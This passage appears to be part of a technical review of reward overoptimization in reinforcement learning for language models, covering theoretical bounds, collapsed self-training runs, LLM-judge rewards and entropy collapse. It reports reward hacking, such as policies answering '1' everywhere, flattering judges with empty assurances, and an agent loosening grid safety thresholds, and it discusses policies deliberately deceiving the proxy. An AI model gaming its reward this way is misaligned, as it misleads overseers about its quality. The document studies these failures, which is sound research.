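Here v is the arbitrary-goal level plus half a standard deviation of the true reward obtained at that level. The attainability a is the highest probability with which a capable agent can bring about any one chosen outcome, averaged over environments. The factor 1/a appears because many good outcomes will be out of reach, so the proxy has to identify about 1/a good outcomes before one is likely to be attainable.

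If T is 0.5, v is 0.01 and a is one in a million, the bracket is 2.3 bits and the minimum is 2.3 million bits. The labels of 300,000 comparisons contain at most 300,000 bits, so a proxy trained on them would lead to catastrophe under the theorem's conditions.

Those conditions are strong:

- True reward lies between −1 and 1, and the arbitrary-goal level is not negative.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent and have the same distribution.
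- True reward is independent of which outcomes the agent can bring about.
- Given the true reward, the proxy contains no further information about the environment.

Because true reward is bounded, the theorem predicts that it will fall to a low level rather than without limit. The theorem's baseline also differs from a trained initial policy, which already contains a lot of knowledge. If the initial policy's true reward is higher than the baseline's, as one would hope, it has further to fall.

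The independence of rewards across outcomes is the most doubtful condition, because it means learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax it by sorting outcomes into groups whose members have identical rewards, which allows perfect generalization within a group and none between groups. They argue that this may not help much, since a group of similar outcomes can be as hard to reach as a single one.

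For a language model that writes one response, the bound is weak. If the outcome is the response, a is 1 because the model can produce any response, and the minimum in the example is 2.3 bits. The bound becomes large if an outcome is a prompt together with its response and each prompt is rare. But then the theorem assumes that nothing learned on one prompt helps with another, while the proxies of Aouad and colleagues improved gold reward on unseen prompts. The theorem is more relevant to agents that act in complicated environments. One example given with the theorem is a coding agent that runs an energy grid and is rewarded for few outages. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which reduces outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

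Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimization can help, a result they call Goldilocks' law. For any number of bits above zero, some proxy with no more information than that raises true reward above the baseline at some strength of optimization. The result requires only that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. Together, the two theorems allow true reward to rise and then fall, but they do not locate the peak, and they prove the rise for some proxy, not for every proxy.

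### Which theories can produce the measured curves

Light-tailed errors that are independent of gold reward cannot produce the measured rise and fall under a KL penalty, and neither can the ideal proxy of Aouad and colleagues. Independent heavy-tailed errors can, but gold reward then falls no lower than its starting level. Errors that depend on gold reward can produce both the rise and a fall below the starting level, like the one Wolf and colleagues measured in their first round.

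Kwa and colleagues also think dependence is the most likely explanation for the 2022 results, because their own tests found light tails. They suggest that responses with large errors may activate features in the proxy that people dislike. They don't rule out that a better search would find heavy tails in open reward models, or that OpenAI's reward models had heavier-tailed errors than the ones they tested.

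A fall in gold reward below zero is clearer evidence of dependent proxy errors in best-of-n than in RL. Best-of-n always favours higher proxy reward, so the independence argument applies to it exactly. An RL run can also lower gold reward by damaging the policy in ways unrelated to proxy reward, such as by making its sentences less fluent, so gold reward could fall below zero even if the proxy's errors were independent.

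None of the theories leads to the RL formula, so its slow logarithmic decline remains a description of data. Among the mechanisms that can push gold reward below its starting value, only competition for resources with unlimited damage makes it fall indefinitely. With the invented proxy that has errors on the worst 16% of responses, and in the theorem by Marklund and colleagues, the loss eventually stops growing.

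## Training runs continued long past the peak

The theories disagree about whether gold reward ever stops falling, and runs that continued well past their peak could help test them. Most of the recent examples come from attempts to train models without correct answers. The researchers hoped for steady improvement, but the runs collapsed. The researchers also rarely recorded everything needed to test the formulas.

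### Declines that people judged

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) measured a rise and fall in summary quality, as judged by people, two years before Gao and colleagues fitted their formulas. They trained GPT-3-style models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They fitted a reward model to people's choices between pairs of summaries, then used PPO to maximize its score minus a KL penalty. By varying the penalty, they produced policies at different distances from the initial one. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

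Mild optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. With stronger optimization, the labellers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually they liked them less as the predicted score rose.

This curve is based on human judgements rather than a gold model's scores, so it is more direct evidence of what people want than the 2022 experiments. But human judgements are noisy. On a sample of comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Short summaries also limit how far such a curve can extend. Kwa and colleagues found an adversarial string with a KL of 10 nats per token. At that rate, a 48-token summary has a KL of 480 nats.

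In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained chat models of up to 52 billion parameters. During RL, the score from their preference model (another name for a reward model) rose roughly in proportion to d. That score is the proxy reward, so its rise is only weak evidence of better quality.

As a check, they trained two preference models on separate halves of their comparisons, optimized a policy against one and scored it with the other. They report significant robustness failures once policies reached much higher scores. This check catches only errors that the two models don't share. For example, the crowdworkers often preferred answers with broken links, and that preference appears in both halves of the data.

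The same work contains a conversion that shows why human comparisons cannot measure a very large fall. If one policy's responses score Δ lower than another's, people should prefer them with probability

1 / (1 + exp(Δ))

A policy that scores 1 point lower than another wins 27% of comparisons against it. A policy that scores 5 points lower wins 0.7%, and one that scores 13 points lower wins about two in a million. A few hundred comparisons are too few to distinguish the last two rates, so the measured win rate would be about zero whether the score kept falling indefinitely or leveled off at −5.

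Later studies of overoptimization, including those by Gao and colleagues and by Wolf and colleagues, have mostly used a model instead of human judges. A model can score as many responses as the researchers want, and its scores can fall well below the starting level, but they again differ from people's judgments.

### Training on the majority answer

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) continued a training run until the policy was useless. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, without giving it any correct answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and they treated the most common final answer as correct. If 14 solutions ended in 12 and no other answer had as many votes, those 14 earned a reward of 1 and the rest earned 0, whether or not 12 was right. Each training step covered 16 problems, and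 they took a new vote for each batch.

The proxy reward in this setup was the model's agreement with itself. The measure of true performance was accuracy on three problem sets outside the training data: the 2024 and 2025 rounds of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and a set from the related AMC competition.

The clearest collapse came on DAPO, a training set of 17,398 competition problems. Accuracy at first rose as fast as in a comparison run that used the correct answers. It roughly doubled and peaked between steps 400 and 600, before the model had seen every problem once. The peak was about 75% of the accuracy that the comparison run eventually reached.

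Then agreement among solutions jumped and accuracy collapsed. KL from the base model, averaged over tokens, rose sharply just as accuracy began to fall. By step 1,200 the model answered 1 to every problem, along with a few unrelated words or symbols. Its whole response to a question about perfect squares was the word "espionage", a dash and the answer 1. This useless policy earns the highest possible reward because all 32 solutions give the same answer.

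On MATH, an easier set of 12,000 problems, the collapse came only after more than two passes through the data. On 919 older AIME problems there was no collapse in ten passes, but at 16 problems per step that is only about 570 steps, by which point the DAPO run had barely peaked. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO, but it stayed stable on MATH and gave mixed results on the AIME problems.

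Problem difficulty also seems to matter. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, accuracy held up for three passes, or about as many steps as one pass through the full set. Agreement quickly settled near 0.9, so the model had little to gain by increasing it further. They acknowledge that a longer run on the easy problems could still collapse.

### Why agreement alone should lead to a plateau

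Theory predicts a milder outcome for this kind of training. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove that the probability of the majority answer goes to 1 if the same answer keeps its majority throughout training and each update makes it more likely. If each round of training fully optimized the policy against the current vote with a KL penalty λ, the odds of the majority answer would grow by a factor of e^(1/λ) per round. In the limit, the policy writes only those of the initial policy's solutions that end in the majority answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proposition and notes that the model locks in a wrong answer just as firmly as a right one.

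The limiting policy is close to the initial policy. Its KL from the initial policy on a given problem is −log p, where p is the initial probability of the majority answer. If that answer starts with half the votes, the KL is 0.69 nats.

Accuracy usually ends higher than it began. Suppose the correct answer leads with 60% of the votes on six problems out of ten, while on the other four a wrong answer leads with 50% and the correct one has 20%. Accuracy starts at 44% and reaches 60% once the model always gives the leading answer to each problem, at an average KL of 0.58 nats. Accuracy would fall overall only if the correct answer were often a close runner-up. On all three test sets that Shafayat and colleagues used, the majority answer was more accurate than a single answer.

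This plateau occurs in practice. Shafayat and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model directly on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, again without giving it the answers. The model settled on one answer for nearly every problem, and its accuracy stayed high.

The DAPO collapse violated the theorem's first assumption, because the majority answer changed to 1 on many problems. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that when a large training set keeps supplying new problems, giving the same answer to all of them is easier to learn than settling on an answer to each of thousands. The KL penalty did little to prevent this. Its coefficient was 0.001, so if it applied to the whole response, raising agreement from 0.7 to 1 would have offset the penalty on up to 300 nats of KL.

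In another run, the base model voted once on every problem, and training used those answers as fixed labels. Accuracy reached a similar level without the instability. A model that answers 1 everywhere gets almost no reward against fixed labels, since few of them are 1.

Training on fixed labels can work even when most of them are wrong. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, replaced the correct answers to some training problems with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels corrupted. Llama models on the same subjects, and a Qwen model on graph puzzles, got worse when 50% were corrupted.

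The DAPO run provides only limited evidence about the gold-reward curves because its labels changed during training. Gao and colleagues held the proxy fixed while the policy changed. Under majority voting, the policy also changes the proxy, and that feedback caused the damage.

### Collapses reported in 2026

Other groups have since seen the same thing. When Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B by majority vote on 1,024 science problems, accuracy improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as the policy converged on a single output. In these experiments, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had already been trained on mathematics, gained from majority voting, and it did so in both mathematics and science. The researchers connect this to the model's earlier training. In their account, models that already reasoned well in a subject could learn from a poor reward, while the others soon learned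 to satisfy it without answering correctly.

He et al. asked whether better settings could prevent the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards that the model computes from its own outputs. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of solutions per problem, and nearly every run eventually deteriorated. When they combined the most stable settings, training still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the data.

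The rewards failed in different ways. Majority voting and self-certainty, which rewards confident next-token predictions, declined gradually and did not collapse within the first pass. A reward equal to the probability of the whole response made answers very short, because each added token lowers that probability. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of 35% and a 100-token response has a probability of 0.003%. Two rewards for low average entropy made the model repeat itself, because repeated tokens are easy to predict.

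Even the ranking of these rewards by stability varies between studies. Self-certainty was among the most stable rewards for He and colleagues, who tuned the settings for each reward separately, but it collapsed in every setting that Rahman and colleagues tested. The shape of the decline after the peak evidently depends on the model and the training settings as well as on the reward.

A model can also improve on some problems while its gold reward collapses on others. He and colleagues trained the model separately on six problems for which its highest-reward solution was mostly wrong. It became more confident in its mistakes on those problems but went from wrong to right on two unseen ones. Two test problems are too few to generalize from, but the result shows that gold reward can depend heavily on which prompts researchers use to measure it.

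Several groups have tried to repair the vote:

- *JURY-RL* (2026) accepts the majority answer only if a formal proof confirms it. The number of different answers per problem stayed high, whereas plain majority voting quickly reduced it to one dominant answer. Rewarding the majority anyway when the proof failed lowered average scores by 6.1 percentage points compared with the method's own fallback.
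- Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, take the label from a vote on a rephrased version of the problem, or from a slowly updated copy of the model. Their runs were more stable than those with ordinary self-generated rewards. But a policy that answers 1 to everything would still earn full reward on the rephrased problems, so the rephrasing makes this policy harder to find without making it less attractive.

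*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) lists collapse as one of three known failures of training without labels. The model may also fail more mildly, by reinforcing preferences it already had or by losing a correct answer because most of its solutions agree on a wrong one.

Program-computed rewards can also diverge from accuracy. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book on training with such rewards, Verma (2026) mentions a run whose reward rose for 1,302 steps while its accuracy fell.

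### Rewards from a model that judges the answer

The recent experiments closest to the 2022 design use a language model as the judge. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) give the judge a problem and a solution and ask whether the answer is correct. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the judge assigns to "yes". In their main experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base both wrote and judged the solutions, using its latest weights in both roles. They measured true performance by accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

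Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did with correct answers. Rentschler and Roberts then continued training long after accuracy stopped improving. The reward kept rising, but accuracy dropped sharply. The solutions had become formulaic, with repeated final answers and empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The policy seems to have exploited the judge's tendency to agree with confident statements.

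A judge that changes with the policy raises the same difficulty as a moving vote. But Rentschler and Roberts also tried judges with frozen weights, which are fixed proxies like the 2022 reward models. With two of them, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B, accuracy peaked and then declined, so a decline doesn't require a moving proxy.

Averaging four judges made the reward smoother but did not prevent the late collapse. The policy found phrases that most of the judges accepted. This fits the theorem by Monteiro Paes and colleagues that averaging removes only errors that differ between proxies. Showing the judge the correct answer for a small share of the problems did help. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge saw answers to 10% of the problems, and fell only slightly when it saw 1%.

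### How the falls compare with the RL formula

The DAPO run allows a rough comparison. Accuracy about doubled at its peak, so zero accuracy is about as far below the starting level as the peak is above it. By step 1,200, accuracy must have been close to zero, because the model was right only on problems whose answer was 1.

The RL formula reaches the same level at 13 times the peak KL. Comparing it with a run for which only the step count is known requires an assumption about how KL grows with steps. The table shows the formula's predictions for step 1,200, in multiples of the gain at the peak. The observed value is about −1.

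| Assumed step of the peak | If KL grows with the square of steps | If KL grows in proportion to steps |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | −0.30 | 0.78 |
| 500 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| 600 | 0.61 | 0.92 |

In every case the real fall was much faster. However, KL jumped in this run rather than growing smoothly, and a fall that looks sudden over training steps can be gradual when plotted against KL. If KL rose thirteenfold between the peak and step 1,200, the result would agree with the formula.

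The reported KL cannot settle this, because it is an average per token and the responses seem to have become much shorter. The sample responses from step 1,200 are only a few tokens long. As a hypothetical example, suppose a solution at the peak has 600 tokens and averages 0.05 nats per token, while a collapsed response has 6 tokens and averages 5 nats per token. KL per token has risen a hundredfold, but KL per response is 30 nats in both cases. The formula uses KL per response, so its input would be unchanged even though accuracy had fallen from its peak to nearly zero.

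The way the researchers estimated KL adds another error. For each sampled token, they computed

π₀/π − 1 − log(π₀/π)

where π₀ and π are now the token's probabilities under the base model and the trained policy. This is correct on average, but part of the average comes from tokens that the policy almost never produces. Suppose that the policy is now practically certain of a token to which the base model gave a probability of 90%. The true KL at that position is 0.105 nats, but the estimate from the sampled token is 0.005. For a policy that has lost most of its randomness, the measured KL can therefore be far too low.

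Accuracy cannot fall below zero, so once it reaches zero its curve also looks the same whether the underlying quality has levelled off or is still getting worse. A model that writes "espionage" before its answer and one that writes a page of gibberish both score zero.

In the voting runs, the policy should stop there because each solution's reward counts only relative to the rewards of the other solutions to the same problem. When all 32 agree, every solution earns 1, so there are no differences left and the vote no longer changes the policy. A reward model's score has no maximum that is so easy to reach, so a policy trained on it could keep changing long after its answers had become useless.

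The gradual declines that He and colleagues saw with majority voting and self-certainty look more like the formula's smooth curve, as do the human preferences from Stiennon and colleagues. But this smoothness is weak support for the formula, because the rival curves that return to zero are just as smooth. Accuracy over training steps also lacks a KL axis, as the DAPO run does.

Wolf and colleagues' first round of runs is a better test, because they used learned reward models and a separate gold model, and measured KL. Gold reward fell below its starting level at about 200 nats. Under the RL formula, this crossing comes at 7.4 times the peak KL, which would put the peak at about 27 nats. The best-of-n formula would put the peak at about 50 nats. A peak near 27 nats would support the RL formula, at least up to the crossing.

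Even this run covers only the start of the range far beyond the peak. If the peak was at 27 nats, a hundred times the peak KL is 2,700 nats, where the formula predicts a loss of 13 times the original gain. A policy that has just fallen below its starting level has lost only slightly more than it gained. These results are consistent with the larger loss but don't demonstrate it.

### Deliberate manipulation of the proxy

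When Gao and colleagues advised caution about extrapolation, they assumed that their policies were too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose. The collapses above don't require that ability. A policy can arrive at the answer 1 through ordinary updates that each make a slightly more popular answer slightly more common. Trial and error also explains the phrases that got Rentschler and Roberts's judges to output yes, although these look more like manipulation. If a confident sentence happens to raise the probability of a yes, training makes that sentence more frequent.

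These experiments used policies of 1 to 14 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the assumption still holds for the most capable models of 2026.

If the extrapolation fails, gold reward could fall at a much smaller KL than the curve predicts. Suppose the initial policy already deceives the proxy in one response out of 1,000. A policy that always deceives it, but keeps the relative probabilities of those deceptive responses, has a KL of only 6.9 nats from the initial policy. If the initial rate is one in a million, the KL is 13.8 nats. In the RL example with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, gold reward is still rising at both distances, so a curve fitted to earlier points would not predict the drop.

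## Entropy collapse and where a long run stops on the curve

A long run may not reach the far end of a fitted gold-reward curve, because KL can stop rising before training ends. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, and a policy that always writes the same response leaves the optimizer with no differences to learn from. The earlier KL stops rising, the less of the predicted curve the run covers.

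### Why training lowers entropy

Policy entropy measures how uncertain a policy is about what to write next. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define it as the average, over prompts and over positions in the response, of

−Σ p log p

where the sum runs over all tokens that could come next and p is the probability of each. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69 nats. If one of them has a probability of 99%, the entropy is 0.056 nats. Entropy collapse is the fall of this average towards zero.

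Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, make a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. In GRPO, the advantage is the response's reward minus the average reward of all responses sampled for the same prompt. For one update with learning rate η, Cui and colleagues derive

change in entropy ≈ −η · covariance of (log p) and (p · advantage)

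with the covariance taken over tokens drawn from the policy. Entropy therefore falls when the tokens that the policy already favours also earn more than average.

Suppose a policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20%. If only the first earns a reward, the covariance is 0.071 and entropy falls by 0.071η. If only the second earns a reward, entropy at first rises by the same amount, then starts to fall once the second token becomes the more likely one. A fixed reward with a single best answer therefore eventually pushes entropy to zero, even if the policy initially preferred another answer.

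In a test with Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance stayed positive throughout training. It was larger on easy problems, where the model's preferred answer is more often correct.

This derivation treats the score of every token as a separate parameter, which isn't true of a neural network. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* and prove that a sufficiently probable response lowers entropy if its advantage is positive and raises it if its advantage is negative. These effects don't cancel in GRPO, even though its advantages average zero for each prompt, because the model is more confident in its better responses, and higher confidence makes the effect on entropy larger.

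### Accuracy as a function of entropy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families. They used mathematics and programming problems whose answers could be checked automatically, and applied no KL penalty. Entropy fell steeply at first and then slowly approached zero, while accuracy rose steeply and then slowly. Averaged over the 11 runs, the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps accounted for 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain. By step 800, these shares were 94% and 93%.

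Accuracy R and entropy H followed a simple formula:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

At zero entropy, exp(H) is 1, so accuracy reaches a ceiling of b − a. With made-up values of a = 0.3 and b = 0.7, accuracy is 21% at an entropy of 0.5 nats, 37% at 0.1 nats and 40% at zero. Close to zero entropy, the remaining gain in accuracy is about a · H.

The formula fitted more than 200 points per curve with two coefficients. Cui and colleagues fitted it to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and predicted the next 200. The final predictions were off by 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming.

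This extrapolation is much safer than extending a gold-reward curve to a hundred times its peak KL. Entropy cannot fall below zero, and the measured points already come close to zero, so the ceiling lies just beyond the data. KL has no comparable endpoint near the measured range.

However, R is accuracy as verified by a checker, and the same kind of check supplied the reward, so the formula doesn't directly describe gold reward under a flawed proxy. It also can't represent overoptimization, because the R it predicts can only rise as entropy falls. If a similar law held for a learned reward model, it would most naturally describe the proxy reward, while gold reward could rise or fall over the same drop in entropy.

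Cui and colleagues see their result as consistent with the 2022 formulas, partly because entropy and KL are similar quantities. The similarity is only partial, because KL also depends on cross-entropy. They caution that their law may not be universal, since groups using other models or training data have reported different entropy patterns.

### How a collapsed policy stops moving

If every response sampled for a prompt earns the same reward, each one equals the average, all advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Suppose that one response has a probability of 0.999. The chance that 32 samples are all identical is

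0.999³² = 0.97

so 97% of the groups sampled for this prompt teach the policy nothing. PPO replaces the group average with a learned prediction of the reward, but the effect is the same once that prediction is accurate.

KL on this prompt then stays close to the negative log probability of the response under the initial policy. If the response has 100 tokens and the initial policy gave them an average log probability of −0.3 nats, KL stops near 30 nats. Gold reward stays near the gold score of that response.

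The remaining 3% of groups usually contain one different response. GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so one different response among 32 gets an advantage of +5.6 or −5.6, however small the difference in reward. If its reward is higher, the policy can start moving again. But GRPO can only reinforce a better response after the policy samples it, and a response with a probability of one in a billion appears about once in 31 million groups of 32.

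The policy can keep changing for two other reasons. A KL penalty or entropy bonus still affects the updates when all rewards are equal. All prompts also share the same network weights, so updates from prompts with varied responses can change the answer to a prompt whose responses have collapsed.

Whole responses can also differ from each other after token entropy collapses. At an average of 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token response has an entropy of about 10 nats, so two samples from the policy will nearly always differ somewhere in their wording.

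Overoptimization against a reward model can continue at an entropy low enough to stop a run rewarded by a right-or-wrong check. The check gives all correct solutions the same reward, so the update can vanish while their wording still varies. A reward model scores slightly different wordings slightly differently, and those differences keep changing the policy.

### Collapse before the peak, after it, or not at all

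The RL example with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 peaks at 20 nats and returns to zero at 148 nats. The table shows what the formula predicts if KL stops at different points.

| What happens to entropy | Final KL | Predicted gold reward | Gold reward plotted against training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse before the peak | 10 nats | 0.85 | Rises, then stays flat |
| Collapse after the peak | 300 nats | −1.2 | Rises, falls, then stays flat |
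| No collapse | 2,000 nats and rising | −12 | Rises, then keeps falling |

When a run collapses at 10 nats, its gold reward stays near the curve's peak for as long as training continues. The same reward model could still produce the predicted fall in a run with more varied responses, so an observer who sees only the collapsed run might wrongly conclude that the reward model is safe to optimize without limit.

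In the second run, training longer does no further damage, but it can't repair the existing damage because the policy no longer samples the better responses it used to write. Wolf and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the poor results of their carried-over policies.

Keeping entropy high lets a run reach the far end of the curve but doesn't guarantee that it will. A more varied policy has a lower KL at a given cross-entropy. Varied responses may also make the whole policy less likely to settle on one exploit.

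To test the formula, a researcher has to record KL and entropy along with gold reward. If gold reward and KL level off together, the run has stopped moving along the curve and provides no evidence about gold reward at higher KL. If gold reward levels off while KL keeps climbing, the formula's predicted fall is wrong for that run.

For long responses, entropy collapse alone can also produce a very large KL. If we draw one response per prompt from the initial policy and build a new policy that always gives that response, the new policy's average KL is exactly the entropy of the initial policy's responses. For responses of 10,000 tokens at 0.3 nats each, that is 3,000 nats, or about 150 times the peak KL in the example. The RL formula predicts a gold reward of about −16 at this distance, but the new policy's average gold reward is zero because its responses are ordinary samples from the initial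 policy.

Reinforcement learning would not produce exactly this policy, because it selects for proxy reward. But the construction shows that losing variety can add KL without harming quality. A long-reasoning model whose entropy collapses at a KL of thousands of nats could be far better than the formula predicts, because much of that KL comes from lost variety.

### Random tokens with a fixed answer

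Token entropy can also rise while the rewarded part of the response stops varying. After Shafayat and colleagues' majority-vote run collapsed, the model produced essentially random text followed by a fixed final answer.

This policy has also stopped learning, because its answers all agree, but a developer who monitors only the average entropy over tokens would see nothing wrong. The variation in reward within each group of samples and the number of different final answers are more direct warning signs.

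KL rises in this case because the random tokens are very improbable under the base model, and their high entropy offsets only part of that. The two degenerate policies can therefore stop at the same KL, one because it lost variety and the other because it produces nonsense that the base model would hardly ever write. A formula that contains only KL gives the same predicted gold reward for both.

### Gains without a loss of entropy

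Cui and colleagues' law suggests that a policy trades entropy for accuracy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether this trade is necessary. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the DAPO problems and added an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its level before training. The bonus grew stronger while entropy was below that level and weaker once entropy had recovered.

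Entropy dropped at first, then returned to its original level and fluctuated around it, while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising. In a run without the bonus, entropy collapsed, and accuracy levelled off early and ended lower. So this model did not need to lose entropy to improve.

They also measured the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy on seven benchmarks, with accuracy averaged over 64 responses per problem. A correlation of −1 would mean that accuracy always rose as entropy fell.

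| Benchmark | Type of task | Correlation of entropy and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | programming | −0.89 |
| Minerva Math | mathematics | −0.15 |
| AMC 2023 | mathematics | −0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | mathematics | 0.05 |
| MATH500 | mathematics | 0.09 |
| AIME 2024 | mathematics | 0.42 |
| IF-Eval | following instructions | 0.63 |

Only the programming benchmark shows the strong negative relation between entropy and accuracy that the law suggests, even though all the training problems were mathematical. On IF-Eval, accuracy tended to be higher when entropy was higher. These results show that entropy is a poor general stand-in for quality, even when the reward is correct. They don't refute the fits by Cui and colleagues, which describe training without entropy control.

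Entropy loss also made the model's confidence a weaker indicator of correctness. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave higher probabilities to its correct responses than to its incorrect ones. After GRPO, both kinds had become more probable and the gap between them had narrowed. The effect was stronger when Jin and colleagues deliberately pushed entropy down. Self-rewarding methods that rely on the model's confidence may therefore work less well once entropy has collapsed.

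### Controlling the entropy curve

The simplest control is a fixed bonus for entropy, but Cui and colleagues found it hard to tune. Coefficients of 0.001 and below had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. At 0.005 entropy held steady, but accuracy was no better than with the other settings. A KL penalty towards the initial policy also stabilized entropy, but it lowered accuracy.

Another control is the clipping limit in PPO and GRPO. By default, these methods stop pushing a token's probability up once it has grown by 20% within one batch of updates. This mainly restrains rare tokens, because a token at 1% can get only to about 1.2%, while a token at 90% can reach certainty without hitting the limit. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit to 28%, entropy no longer collapsed and even increased. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, the same change helped early on, but training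 gradually became unstable and accuracy declined.

Cui and colleagues instead target the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the top 0.02% of tokens contributed 5.7 on average, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. One of their methods, KL-Cov, penalizes changes in these tokens' probabilities. It acted on at most 0.2% of tokens, but once entropy under ordinary GRPO had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times as high. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for the 7B model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for the 32B model.

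These gains also mean that the ceiling b − a is where ordinary training ends up without intervention, not a fixed limit of the model.

More recent methods aim for a chosen level of entropy. *EntroPIC* (2025) adjusts the weights of responses with positive and negative advantages based on the current and past gaps between entropy and its target. *Arbitrary Entropy Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that accuracy rises and then falls as the entropy level increases.

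Li and colleagues control the whole entropy curve with Entrocraft, a method that discards some of the sampled responses before each update. When entropy is below the target range, it discards responses with positive advantages, so the policy learns only what to avoid. It discards those with negative advantages when entropy is above the range. This moves entropy to its target within a few steps. The best schedule they compared started high and declined linearly to a slightly lower level.

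With this schedule, a 4-billion-parameter model outperformed an 8-billion-parameter baseline, and accuracy kept improving for up to four times as long before it levelled off. On AIME 2025, the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts was 50% higher than the baseline's.

These gains are all in accuracy on tasks with checkable answers. With a flawed reward model, the same methods could let gold reward fall further, by preventing a collapse that would have acted as accidental early stopping. Suppose a run would have collapsed at its gold-reward peak, but entropy control lets it continue for four times as many steps. If KL grows in proportion to steps, the run ends at four times the peak KL, where the RL formula predicts that 61% of the peak gain remains. If KL grows with the square of steps, the run ends at 16 times the peak KL, where the formula predicts gold reward below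 its starting value by 1.5 times the peak gain.

### Saturating curves of accuracy against compute

Verified rewards allow much longer runs without a predicted fall. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours, or 7,400 steps. They measured its pass rate, the share of correct responses, on 1,000 problems kept out of training. After an initial stretch that they leave out of the fit, the pass rate R follows an S-shaped curve in the compute C:

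R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the initial pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which half of the total gain has been reached, and B determines how steep the rise is. The curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the second half of the run when extended.

The 2022 formulas predict a fall at the far end of the curve, whereas this one predicts a plateau. One reason is that the reward in these runs is the quality being measured. A response earns a high reward only if its final answer is correct, so the optimizer cannot gain by giving wrong answers. The proxy therefore has no error, which is what β describes in the 2022 formulas.

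The pass rate is also bounded, and the updates fade as problems approach its limits. Khatri and colleagues sample 16 responses per problem. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time, all 16 rewards are equal in 19% of groups. At 99%, they are equal in 85% of groups. Rewards are also usually equal for problems the model almost never solves. To avoid wasting compute, Khatri and colleagues leave groups with equal rewards out of the update and stop using problems once their pass rate reaches 90%. A learned reward model rarely gives equal scores, so its updates don't fade in the same way.

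Performance can still decline when the reward is verified. The baseline recipe of Khatri and colleagues became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of responses reached the length limit. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer also raised the curve's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Cui and colleagues, by contrast, found that the same curve fitted three different algorithms, which suggested that its ceiling depended on the model and the data rather than the algorithm.

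The predicted final pass rate depends on the choice of formula here too. Khatri and colleagues also fitted a power law with a ceiling to the same run. It predicted an eventual pass rate of 100% when fitted to the points from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, but 74% when the points below 5,000 were left out. The S-shaped curve gave 64.5% both times, close to the roughly 65% at which the run levelled off. The two formulas have the same mathematical form far above C_mid, so the difference comes entirely from how each fits the early points.

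The S-shaped curve can only rise towards its ceiling, just as the 2022 formulas can only peak and then fall, so its fit is not evidence that gold reward would level off under a flawed proxy. The S-shaped curve is also plotted against compute, while the 2022 formulas use KL. If KL stops growing during a run, even the RL formula gives a plateau in gold reward against compute, at whatever height the curve had reached.

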